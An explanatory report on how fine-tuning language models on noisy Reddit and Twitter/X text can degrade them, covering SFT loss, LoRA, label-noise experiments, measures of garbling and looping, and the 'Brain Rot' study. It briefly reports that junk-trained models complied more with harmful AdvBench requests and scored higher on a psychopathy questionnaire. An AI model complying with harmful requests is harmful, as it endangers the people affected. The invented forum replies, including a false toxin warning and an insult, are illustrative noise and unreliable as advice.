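# Why language models can collapse when fine-tuned on noisy user-generated text

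## How fine-tuning works and what collapse means

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection. Companies and hobbyists use it to give a general model a particular skill, subject or tone. Comments from sites such as Reddit and Twitter/X are tempting training data because they are plentiful and already come as posts with replies. They also contain errors, jokes, insults and the remains of deleted messages, and some models fine-tuned on them soon stop producing readable sentences. Possible causes include false or irrelevant replies, generally low-quality posts, wording the model would never have produced itself, and a badly configured training run that would have failed on other data too. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how training changes a model and what has gone wrong when someone says it has collapsed.

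### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in existing text, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token more probable.

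Pretraining does this on enormous amounts of raw text. Continual pretraining carries on in the same way with new raw text, such as a whole Reddit thread saved as one document. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs, each made of a prompt and a desired reply, and the reply is the target text that the model learns to produce. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the standard SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

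$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its reply, and $N$ is the number of reply tokens in the whole dataset. This loss is called cross-entropy. A target token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one at 0.01 adds 4.6, and one at 0.0001 adds 9.2. Prompt tokens add nothing, although the model still receives them as input. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a commercial model, also describes computing the loss only on reply tokens, sometimes with a little pretraining data mixed in or a penalty for moving the model's weights far from their starting values. Leaving prompt tokens out of the loss is more a convention than a proven optimum. When Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different loss weights for prompt and reply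 tokens, leaving out the prompt tokens and counting the reply tokens fully did not give the best average score for any combination of model and dataset.

Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of, say, 64 pairs, the program computes the gradient $g$, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. One step then moves all the weights $\theta$ a short way downhill:

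$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step moves the weights. Most runs use an optimizer such as AdamW, which also rescales each weight's change according to the recent size of its gradients. Chatterjee and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for most models. They raised the rate gradually over the first 1 percent of steps, which is called warmup, and then let it decay.

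Fine-tuning runs can be very short. Training on 6,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 94 steps, and the model can be damaged well before the end. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written answers and code, and saw incoherent answers appear after 5 to 10 steps, or 320 to 640 examples at the study's usual batch size.

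### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then uses $W' = W + \gamma BA$ in place of $W$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA and full fine-tuning need different learning rates. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, but that its best learning rate was about ten times higher. A learning rate copied from a LoRA recipe is therefore roughly ten times too high for full fine-tuning. Typical defaults can also be too high for either method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained classifiers to flag unsafe prompts, began with 2×10⁻⁴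 for LoRA and 2×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and found that accuracy peaked at a quarter of each. Compared with those peaks, the starting rates lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

LoRA is known for preserving what the original model knew, and some evidence supports this. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six methods that train only small additions or transformations, and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting in full fine-tuning, and that trying several rates can produce fully fine-tuned models that learn more and forget less than models trained with LoRA.

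LoRA also doesn't make a model immune to false target text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on GPT-2, a small model, trained to label reviews as positive or negative. It reached 91.3 percent accuracy with clean labels. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, it reached 75.5 percent under full fine-tuning and 73.9 percent under LoRA. The same study cites work by Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) in which LoRA and similar methods were more robust to label noise than full fine-tuning, so it remains unsettled which approach handles noise better. Both results concern accuracy on labelling tasks, which can fall without the model producing garbled text.

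### One thread, six training pairs

Suppose someone posts on a baking forum: "My sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover after three weeks in the fridge. Is it dead?" A scraping script makes a training example from each comment under the post, with the post as the prompt and the comment as the target text. The thread below is invented.

| Kind of reply | Target text |
| --- | --- |
| Good answer | It's starving, not dead. Keep a spoonful, feed it equal weights of flour and water twice a day, and the smell should go within a few days. |
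| Wrong answer | That smell is a toxin and baking won't destroy it. Bin the starter and the jar. |
| Off-topic joke | sir this is a nail salon |
| Dismissive insult | Three weeks without feeding it and you need strangers to explain the smell? Try reading literally any guide, genius. |
| Deletion marker | [deleted] |
| Reply that needs an image | Judging by your second photo, the pink streak near the lid is the real problem. |

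The loss formula has no term for truth, relevance or courtesy, so every training step makes all six replies a little more probable after posts like this one. The wrong answer is label noise, meaning target text that is wrong for its input, though its style could pass for that of the good answer. The deletion marker follows posts on every subject, so the model can lower its loss by making "[deleted]" more likely whatever the prompt contains. With enough such pairs, the natural result is a model that answers real questions with "[deleted]". The comment about the photo was probably helpful to the person who posted it, but a model that receives only the text cannot see the streak and can only learn to mention pictures that nobody sent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had the same problem with human answers that referred to a graph the model could not see, and put them in a separate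 set of broken examples.

Simple cleaning removes only some of this. For *Bubble up*, Zarcone and Kopf (2023) gathered more than 49,000 comments from 20 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). They kept comments of 10 to 512 tokens and dropped any that were marked as removed or deleted or that contained a link. Those rules would discard the deletion marker and the nail salon joke, which is too short, but keep the false warning, the insult and the remark about the photo.

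Zarcone and Kopf also measured how unusual each comment's wording was, which is easy to confuse with how bad the comment is. They used the comment's perplexity under GPT-2, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and rises as the wording becomes less predictable. Comments with community slang, such as "HODL" for holding on to a share on investors' forums, scored high. When they fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 on each subreddit, comments from the stock-trading forum wallstreetbets still had high perplexity under every model except the one trained on that forum. An oddly worded comment can still be correct, and the false warning about toxins was written in standard English. Scraped data contains both odd wording and false claims, so if a model breaks after training on it, you can't tell from the failure alone which was responsible.

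### Four outcomes that share a name

People use "collapse" to describe at least four different results. Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model, "How do I get a stripped screw out?"

| Outcome | Invented answer |
| --- | --- |
| Garbled output | Put the of rubber screw when band it's gently, edit: thanks the driver for out is 3rd torque a. |
| Repetition loop | Put a rubber band over the screw. Put a rubber band over the screw. Put a rubber band over the screw. (And so on up to the length limit.) |
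| Fluent imitation of curt or hostile users | Have you tried not wrecking it in the first place? Google is free. |
| Loss of ability with fluent output | Warm the screw with a hair dryer until the slot closes up again, then turn it clockwise to remove it. |

Collapse in the strict sense is a fast change during training after which most outputs are incoherent, repetitive or empty. Rude or confidently useless answers do not count as collapse.

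The distinction matters because the loss function explains some of these outcomes far more easily than others. It rewards a model for predicting its training text, so training on insults or false advice leads the model to produce them. Gibberish is harder to explain. The insult about the starter and the warning about toxins are both grammatical English, so a model that had only become better at predicting such comments should write more comments like them. If it writes word salad instead, something other than successful imitation has happened, and most of the disagreement about noisy comments is over what that is.

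### How researchers measure each outcome

Researchers usually test for garbling by having a second language model judge each answer. Under a widely used prompt, printed in full in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the judge gives a score from 0 to 100. Zero means text that is not valid English, 50 means a rambling answer that sort of makes sense, and 100 means a clear grasp of the question. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and counts any answer above 50 as coherent. The prompt tells the judge to disregard correctness, and its example of a wrong but coherent answer is "something a mean person might say". The hostile reply about the screw would pass easily. The hair dryer answer would probably pass too, although the prompt is slightly inconsistent here, since it also reserves the top score for answers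 free of hallucinations.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* sorts answers into categories instead. Its incoherence score is the share of answers that are garbled or off-topic, and the researchers generally stopped training or chose an earlier version of the model once that share passed 5 percent. A looser score also counts refusals and satirical or absurd answers, with a limit of 15 percent. A model that had mastered Reddit humour could look broken under this scheme, because a reply like "Sir this is a nail salon" would count as off-topic or satirical even though it is a well-formed sentence. Incoherence rates from the two schemes therefore can't be compared directly, and neither rate is very informative without reading some of the answers.

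To detect loops, researchers count repeated strings of words. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) bases its score on the diversity of two-, three- and four-token sequences, where a diversity of 1 means that no sequence occurs twice. Ten copies of the rubber band sentence contain 69 word pairs, only 7 of which are distinct, so their diversity is about 0.1. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures coverage, the share of the output taken up by a single recurring sequence, which would be close to 100 percent for those ten copies. Neither measure detects word salad, because scrambled text rarely repeats itself.

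Length is more likely to mislead, since long answers repeat more phrases than short ones even when nothing is wrong with them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three definitions of looping and found that all three largely tracked text length. The fine-tuned model had appeared to loop 29 times less than the original, but this difference turned out to be purely an effect of length.

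A loop is also weak evidence about the training data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that always favouring the most likely words was enough to make early language models loop, and that the problem has returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes how loops tend to sustain themselves, because each repetition makes the next one more probable. The only fair way to check whether fine-tuning caused the looping is to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on the same questions and with the same sampling settings. Those settings include the repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a strong penalty made 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task run to the length limit with steadily worse syntax, and turned a stock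 refusal into "I cannot help with thus". A tester who uses a strong penalty to suppress loops may therefore introduce garbling that fine-tuning didn't cause.

Held-out loss is the same cross-entropy, computed on text that the training run did not include. Loss on unseen comments from the same forum shows whether the model has learned the forum's text, and it can keep falling while the model gets ruder. Loss on general prose shows what the model has forgotten. Li and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on encyclopedia text, and found that models with similar scores on the task they were trained for could differ considerably in how much they forgot. Both measures can miss collapse because the program that computes the loss supplies the correct preceding words at every position, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When the model generates text on its own,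 a bad token becomes part of the context for the next one.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, $\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$, and indicates how large a change a batch would make to the weights. It is available at every training step, without sampling answers from the model. It rises when a batch contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and it can jump along with a loss spike, a sudden rise in training error that may or may not reverse. But the norm doesn't show whether the change improves the model. It can rise harmlessly on a batch in an unfamiliar dialect, and it may not rise at all while thousands of small, consistent steps train the model to give bad advice.

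Benchmark accuracy is the natural measure of lost ability, but it doesn't measure tone, so a model that answers correctly and then insults the user still gets full marks. A low score can also have more than one cause. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2 scored 1.1 percent on the two-way review task before any fine-tuning and 94.1 percent after fine-tuning on clean data. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the original model must mostly have been writing something other than the expected label, rather than misjudging the reviews. Likewise, a fine-tuned model whose score drops to near zero might have lost the ability to do the task, the answer format or the ability to form sentences, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

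### Two other things called collapse

"Model collapse" usually means the decay of models trained on text that earlier models wrote, which is different from the collapse this report covers. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, produced a small, fast version of that decay. They let GPT-2 generate a passage, trained it on that passage, and repeated the cycle. The first passage was ordinary, slightly aimless business prose. By the fiftieth round the text was returning to its own earlier sentences, by the hundredth it was repeating one line about a "final" release, and the run ended at round 133 in pure repetition. Collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and with larger models. The loss on the generated text fell almost to zero while the loss on held-out Wikipedia text rose. Gradients are also small when the training loss is that low, so anyone who watched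 only the training log would have thought the run was going very well.

The end state looks just like a repetition loop from bad fine-tuning, but it arises in the opposite way. GPT-2 was training on its own output, the text closest to what it already predicted, whereas scraped comments come from people who write differently.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some researchers count any rise in test loss as collapse, some count only a rise without limit, and others mean that rare cases disappear from the output. They also describe a graph in which performance got worse and then levelled off, which one group called collapse and another saw as evidence against it.

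The second meaning of collapse is a loss of variety after instruction tuning, often called mode collapse. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, published by the research group EleutherAI, gives the familiar example of ChatGPT, which seemed able to tell only a handful of jokes. The study separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety among its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Each joke may be well formed, so people can detect this loss only by requesting a joke many times and comparing the results, whereas one answer is often enough to spot a model that produces garbled text.

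## The view that wrong and irrelevant replies do the damage

The most obvious explanation is that a model trained on false or irrelevant replies learns to give them. Researchers can test this fairly easily by corrupting a known share of the answers in a good dataset and changing nothing else. When they do, the model's scores usually fall, often by a lot.

### Spoiled answers and spoiled questions

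The broadest test is *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, from April 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion) on three tasks: labelling reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40 percent of the 10,000 or 20,000 training examples for each task.

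One kind of damage, called a label flip in the study, replaces the target text. For reviews, it swaps "positive" and "negative". For questions, it substitutes a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset, so "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" gets "the 10th century". For translation, it substitutes an unrelated French sentence, so a warning about swimming at night is paired with a remark about strawberry season. The last two are close to off-topic replies, since the new text is fluent but belongs to another prompt. The other kinds add typing or grammar errors to the input and leave the target unchanged.

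The scores below are out of 100. They measure accuracy on reviews, word overlap with the right answer (F1) on questions, and overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) on translation.

| Task and model | Clean data | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% with typos | 40% with grammar errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
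| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
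| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Flipped labels lowered Qwen2's score on reviews from 94.4 percent almost to the level of random guessing. Typing and grammar errors never lowered any model's score by more than about 2 points, and sometimes the score went up.

In several cases, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as more labels are flipped. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30 percent of labels flipped than with none, and much worse on questions at 30 percent than at 40. Chance probably explains much of this. The researchers repeated the 40 percent review run with three other random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, and got accuracies of 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. On clean data, the same seeds gave accuracies between 94.0 and 94.5 percent. It also matters which labels are flipped. GPT-2's 75.5 percent came from flipping labels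 that the researchers had selected for their influence on the model. With randomly chosen flips, its accuracy was 82.3 percent.

The comparison between targets and inputs is also a little unfair, because a flip destroys the whole answer while the typing errors affect only about a tenth of the words in an example. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a better-matched test on Llama-2-7B in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*. They replaced one side of each sentence pair with machine translation, either of the whole sentence or word by word. Bad German in the target sharply reduced translation quality, while bad German in the input did much less harm and sometimes left the model better than clean training did.

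Badly damaged inputs can do little harm if the replies are sound. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words in the instructions of about 123,000 examples and kept the answers intact. Llama-3.1-70B then scored 78.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 78.1 after training on the original instructions. This fits how SFT works, since the loss covers only the reply and the model isn't trained to write the damaged text.

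Newer models are no safer from bad answers. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3 on MMLU before fine-tuning, and 59.5, 47.5 and 37.3 after training with 30, 50 and 70 percent noisy answers. Guessing would give 25. The baseline is the untuned model, so training on clean answers might also have caused some of the first drop. On a set of financial texts, training with 30 percent noise raised accuracy from 75.5 to 79.7, but 70 percent noise lowered it to 34.9.

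### Why scattered errors do their harm slowly

The translation results count against the view that off-topic replies do the damage. Llama-2 lost less than 2 points when four in ten of its target sentences were unrelated to the English. This is possible because of how the loss function works.

Take a group of inputs that the model treats alike, with two possible labels, and suppose that a share $q$ of the training labels is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the right label. Cross-entropy pushes each target label up in proportion to the probability it still lacks, so the right labels push with strength $(1-q)(1-p)$ and the wrong ones with strength $qp$. The two balance when

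$$(1-q)(1-p) = qp \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-q$$

With 40 percent of labels flipped, the model should learn to assign the correct label a probability of 60 percent. Outputs in the April 2026 study were always the model's most probable next token, so it would still choose correctly every time. Unrelated sentences are even less likely to be chosen over the right translation, because the wrong 40 percent is split among thousands of different sentences, each far less probable than the right translation.

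This protection depends on always choosing the most probable token, which most chat programs don't do. In those programs, a model that had learned the data's proportions exactly would go off topic about as often as the data did, though its replies would still be fluent.

To do worse than this with the most probable token, a model has to learn the individual errors, or else training has to upset the balance in some other way. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, watched the first of these happen. They trained BERT, an older model that labels text and doesn't write it, to mark names of people, places and organisations in news articles, after randomly changing up to half of the labels. They divide the training into three phases:

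- **Fitting.** The model quickly learns the patterns that explain most of the data, and accuracy rises on both training and test examples.
- **Settling.** For several passes through the data very little changes. The model gives the correct label even for training examples whose label is wrong.
- **Memorisation.** The model learns the wrong labels one by one, and accuracy on new text falls.

During settling, having 30 percent of the labels wrong lowered performance by only 0.9 percent. The related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases, but a BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase, so the protection seems to come from pretraining. In the last phase, accuracy on the wrong labels rose in steps, which Tänzer and colleagues take as a sign that the model was learning them only through repeated exposure to the same examples.

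Models that generate text can follow a similar course. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong sums. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems, although they had never seen those answers in training. They memorised the wrong sums later.

If random errors harm a model because it memorises them, the harm should appear late. Llama-2's review training used 10,000 examples in batches of 16, so the model saw no example twice in the first 625 steps. The GPT-4o models described earlier became partly incoherent after 5 to 10 steps. Large models can remember some things after seeing them once, but gradual memorisation of scattered mistakes is still a poor explanation for damage that fast.

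Some evidence also suggests that the pairing of prompts and replies matters less than one might expect. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models trained only on good responses, without instructions, still learn to follow instructions. This is only partly reassuring about off-topic comments, because leaving out the prompt is different from supplying the wrong one. But it does suggest that models already learn a lot during pretraining about which replies go with which requests.

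### Errors that follow a pattern

Real mistakes are rarely scattered at random. Suppose that 20 percent of the answers on a baking forum are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one on every question, and by the calculation above, the model's first choice will stay right. But if the same errors all fall on a quarter of the questions, perhaps because of a popular myth, then 80 percent of the answers to those questions are wrong. The model will learn the myth, and can do so in the fitting phase, because the myth is a pattern like any other.

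Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found that random label errors did much less harm than errors from simple keyword rules. When they randomly changed 70 percent of the labels in a collection of English news articles, accuracy dropped by only about 10 percent. They labeled Hausa news with keyword rules, such as assigning a text to "Africa" if it names an African country or capital. About half of those labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35 percent. With random errors, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than right ones when training stopped, and many noise-robust training methods rely on that gap. With the keyword rules the losses overlapped much more, so the model was learning both kinds of label at similar rates.

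That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The Hausa set had about 2,000 training texts and the English one 108,000, and BERT-type models are much weaker in Hausa. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, avoided these differences by putting several sets of labels on the same English sentences. Some sets contained real errors by experts, crowd workers, automatic rules or a language model, and for each they made a simulated set that mixed up the categories at similar rates. On average, the real errors lowered the score by 2.5 points more than the simulated ones. The gap was 3.9 points for expert mistakes, but for one set of automatic rules the simulated errors did more harm. A typical human error was to label "Swiss" as a place, whereas the simulation might label "Grand Prix" as one.

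Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that the model began fitting real label errors from the start, whereas it memorised simulated ones only after the usual delay. I expect errors in forum comments to behave more like the real ones, although none of these studies tested forum comments.

Models can learn some patterns from very few examples. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 on English sentences with word-by-word German translations, it began to translate word by word in other directions too. It translated one German complaint into English as "The find I honestly said very annoying," while the version trained on clean data wrote "I find that really annoying." None of the training targets in that run were in English, so the model must have learned word-by-word translation as a general pattern. Training on just 32 sentence pairs could already lower quality. The same flaw in Hausa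 targets did less harm, which the researchers attributed to Llama-2's Hausa being too weak for it to recognize and copy the flaw.

### Where in the model the damage sits

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 and 32 in Llama-2-7B. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* makes three layer-by-layer comparisons between models trained on clean data and models trained on damaged data.

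The first comparison concerns attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Flipped labels generally changed attention more than typos did, but the changes were small everywhere, and the ranking of the most important tokens stayed much the same.

The second comparison measures how much information about the answer each layer contains. For reviews, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment from a layer's internal values. For the other tasks, they fed those values directly into the model's output stage and checked how highly the correct first token ranked. Early layers contained almost no information about the answer in any model. Later layers contained much more, and for reviews, the loss from flipped labels was clearest in these later layers.

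The third comparison asks whether two models organise the same inputs in the same way. Let $H$ and $\tilde H$ be tables of one layer's internal values in the clean and the noisy model, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. Their similarity, called linear CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,\tilde H)=\frac{\lVert \tilde H^{\top}H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top}H\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde H^{\top}\tilde H\rVert_F}$$

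where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two models arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation and scale. Clean models trained with different seeds never scored below 0.89 against each other. Noisy models scored between 0.11 and 0.42 in the cases that the study sets against this baseline. Similarity was generally high in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Qwen2's final layer had changed a lot even for reviews where its answer stayed the same, with a similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.26 where the answer changed.

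So the damage seems concentrated where the model turns its interpretation of the text into an answer, which fits a model that interprets text as well as before but answers wrongly. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the late layers also determine the words of ordinary sentences, and all of these measurements come from the training tasks. The location may also vary by task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) traced memorised wrong labels through several models and found that the layer where the wrong label overtakes the original one differs widely between tasks.

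### Whether lower accuracy is evidence of incoherence

None of these experiments measured incoherence. BERT can't produce a garbled paragraph, because it only assigns labels. A model that scores 37 percent on a multiple-choice exam may still be naming an option every time, but often the wrong one. Even the Llama-2 run that ended at 27.2 percent, described in the study as a collapse, is ambiguous, because the model might have learned to reverse most of the labels or might often have stopped writing one.

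Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned the model Mistral to rate texts, with an explanation alongside each rating, and then replaced the explanations with different kinds of random tokens. Training on most of these versions still produced better ratings than training with no explanations, while training on fully random dictionary words did about as well or slightly worse. The researchers scored only the ratings, so a model that had learned to write nonsense after a good rating would still have scored well.

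The word-by-word translator is the closest example of wrong target text producing garbled output, but its targets were themselves garbled. Of the six sourdough replies described earlier, only the deletion marker could cause collapse through similar imitation, because a model that answers everything with "[deleted]" is giving empty replies.

The experiments also leave open whether the harm comes from the answers being false. A random answer is wrong, but it is usually also something the model would hardly ever have written, and SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. Reinforcement learning separates these two effects, because the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that match the label. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong label the model never produces earns no reward, so it wastes training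 time but teaches nothing false. When they replaced half of the labels with such strings, Qwen3-4B's average score on six maths benchmarks still rose from 24.8 to 36.1. With a tenth replaced, it reached 44.5. SFT, by contrast, trains the model towards every target, however unlikely, so a correct answer in a very unfamiliar style would push it hard too.

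## The view that low-quality social-media posts weaken a model even when nothing is mislabelled

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether low-quality posts harm a model even when none are mislabelled. "Brain rot" is slang for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. The researchers continued the pretraining of four chat models on raw posts from Twitter/X, which come without prompts and so can't be off-topic or carry the wrong label. After this training, the models reasoned less accurately, missed more information in long texts and often complied with more harmful requests. The latest version of the study, from October 2026, adds comparisons that help show how much of this came from the posts being junk.

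### Two definitions of junk

One definition of junk uses only a post's length and its popularity, meaning its total likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500. Control posts have more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero. A clever one-line joke that thousands of people liked is therefore junk, while a long rant that nobody responded to is a control post. I'll call junk under this definition viral.

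The other definition relies on the judgement of GPT-4o-mini, which sorted posts into junk and high-quality. Its instructions were to treat conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam, displays of a perfect lifestyle and posts too brief to have substance as junk. Three human annotators labelled a sample and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 76 percent of it. They considered roughly three in ten of the posts it had marked as junk to be high-quality. Junk of this kind is mostly sensational or superficial, and can be called "sensational" for short.

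The two definitions of junk pick out different posts. Popularity had almost no correlation with GPT-4o-mini's labels (0.07), although longer posts were more likely to be labelled high-quality (0.46). Neither definition separates trivial posts from false ones, because the sensational junk includes misinformation by design and nobody checked whether the viral posts were true.

Each set of posts contained 1.22 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. Xing and colleagues took four models that already followed instructions (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B) and trained them on the posts for three passes, updating every weight at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, so that it would answer questions properly again. The baseline got the same Alpaca fine-tuning without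 first being trained on the posts.

### Scores at each share of junk

ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. In the main test, the model was prompted to think step by step before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts, here about 4,000 tokens. One of its tasks is to pick out the most common words. The table gives Llama-3-8B's scores out of 100 for different mixtures of junk and control posts.

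| Posts used in training | ARC-Challenge, viral junk | Word extraction, viral junk | ARC-Challenge, sensational junk | Word extraction, sensational junk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 77.2 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 96.8 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 97.3 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 68.2 |

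Scores mostly fell as the share of viral junk rose, though the first 20 percent made almost no difference. With sensational junk, Llama-3 did about as well at 80 percent as with none, and nearly all the loss came when junk replaced the last fifth of the control posts. Few scraped datasets are entirely junk, so on this evidence the practical risk from sensational posts looks small.

The worst result was on a RULER task in which the model must identify which variables hold a given value after a long series of assignments. Llama-3 scored 86.3 after training on control posts and 22.4 after training on viral junk.

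The other models lost less than Llama-3 on reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3 scored 14.9 points lower after training on viral junk than after training on control posts, while Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 6.7 lower, Qwen2.5-7B 4.5 and Qwen3-4B 3.9. On RULER as a whole, Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 20.2 points, Llama-3 18.7, Qwen2.5-7B 4.3 and Qwen3-4B 0.8. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. When answering ARC-Challenge without reasoning, Llama-3-70B lost about 5 points and the 8B version lost 5.9. Both figures are relative to a model trained on no posts, and the 70B test had no control run, so the ordinary effects of further training may account for part of the loss.

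GPT-4o rated how far the models complied with the harmful requests in AdvBench, with higher scores meaning more risk. Llama-3 scored 61.4 without training on any posts, 68.0 after training on long, ignored posts, and 88.8 after training on viral junk. But when GPT-4o-mini classified which posts were junk, training on the high-quality posts raised the score to 83.8, about as much as training on the sensational ones, which raised it to 84.4.

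The study's most quotable result is the rise in Llama-3's psychopathy score on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The score was 2.2 at baseline, 39.7 after training on control posts and 75.7 after training on viral junk. Even the long, unpopular control posts therefore raised it a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3 with every mixture, so the result depends heavily on the model and deserves little weight.

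### Short answers instead of reasoning

After training on viral junk, Llama-3 got 501 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini classified 74.8 percent of these failures as having no reasoning. In another 10.6 percent, Llama-3 reasoned without a plan, in 1.2 percent it abandoned a plan partway, and in 11.8 percent it made a factual error. Reasoning was also missing from over 70 percent of the control model's failures by the study's main count, but the junk-trained model failed more often.

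The model seems to have lost less knowledge than the headline figures suggest. When it had to choose an option without reasoning first, it scored 41.6 percent after training on viral junk and 46.2 percent after training on control posts. The gap was 4.6 points, compared with 14.9 when the prompt asked for reasoning. The two tests score answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but much of the loss appears to come from the model skipping the reasoning that used to help it.

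The way models learn explains this fairly easily. A post of under 30 tokens has no room for a worked argument, and a model that gets better at predicting such posts will tend to write briefly. It becomes curt and less able rather than garbled. Guessing gives about 25 percent on ARC-Challenge, so a model that still gets 57.2 percent right must usually be giving readable answers. None of the tests measured incoherence, so occasional garbling could have gone unnoticed, but these results don't look like collapse in the strict sense.

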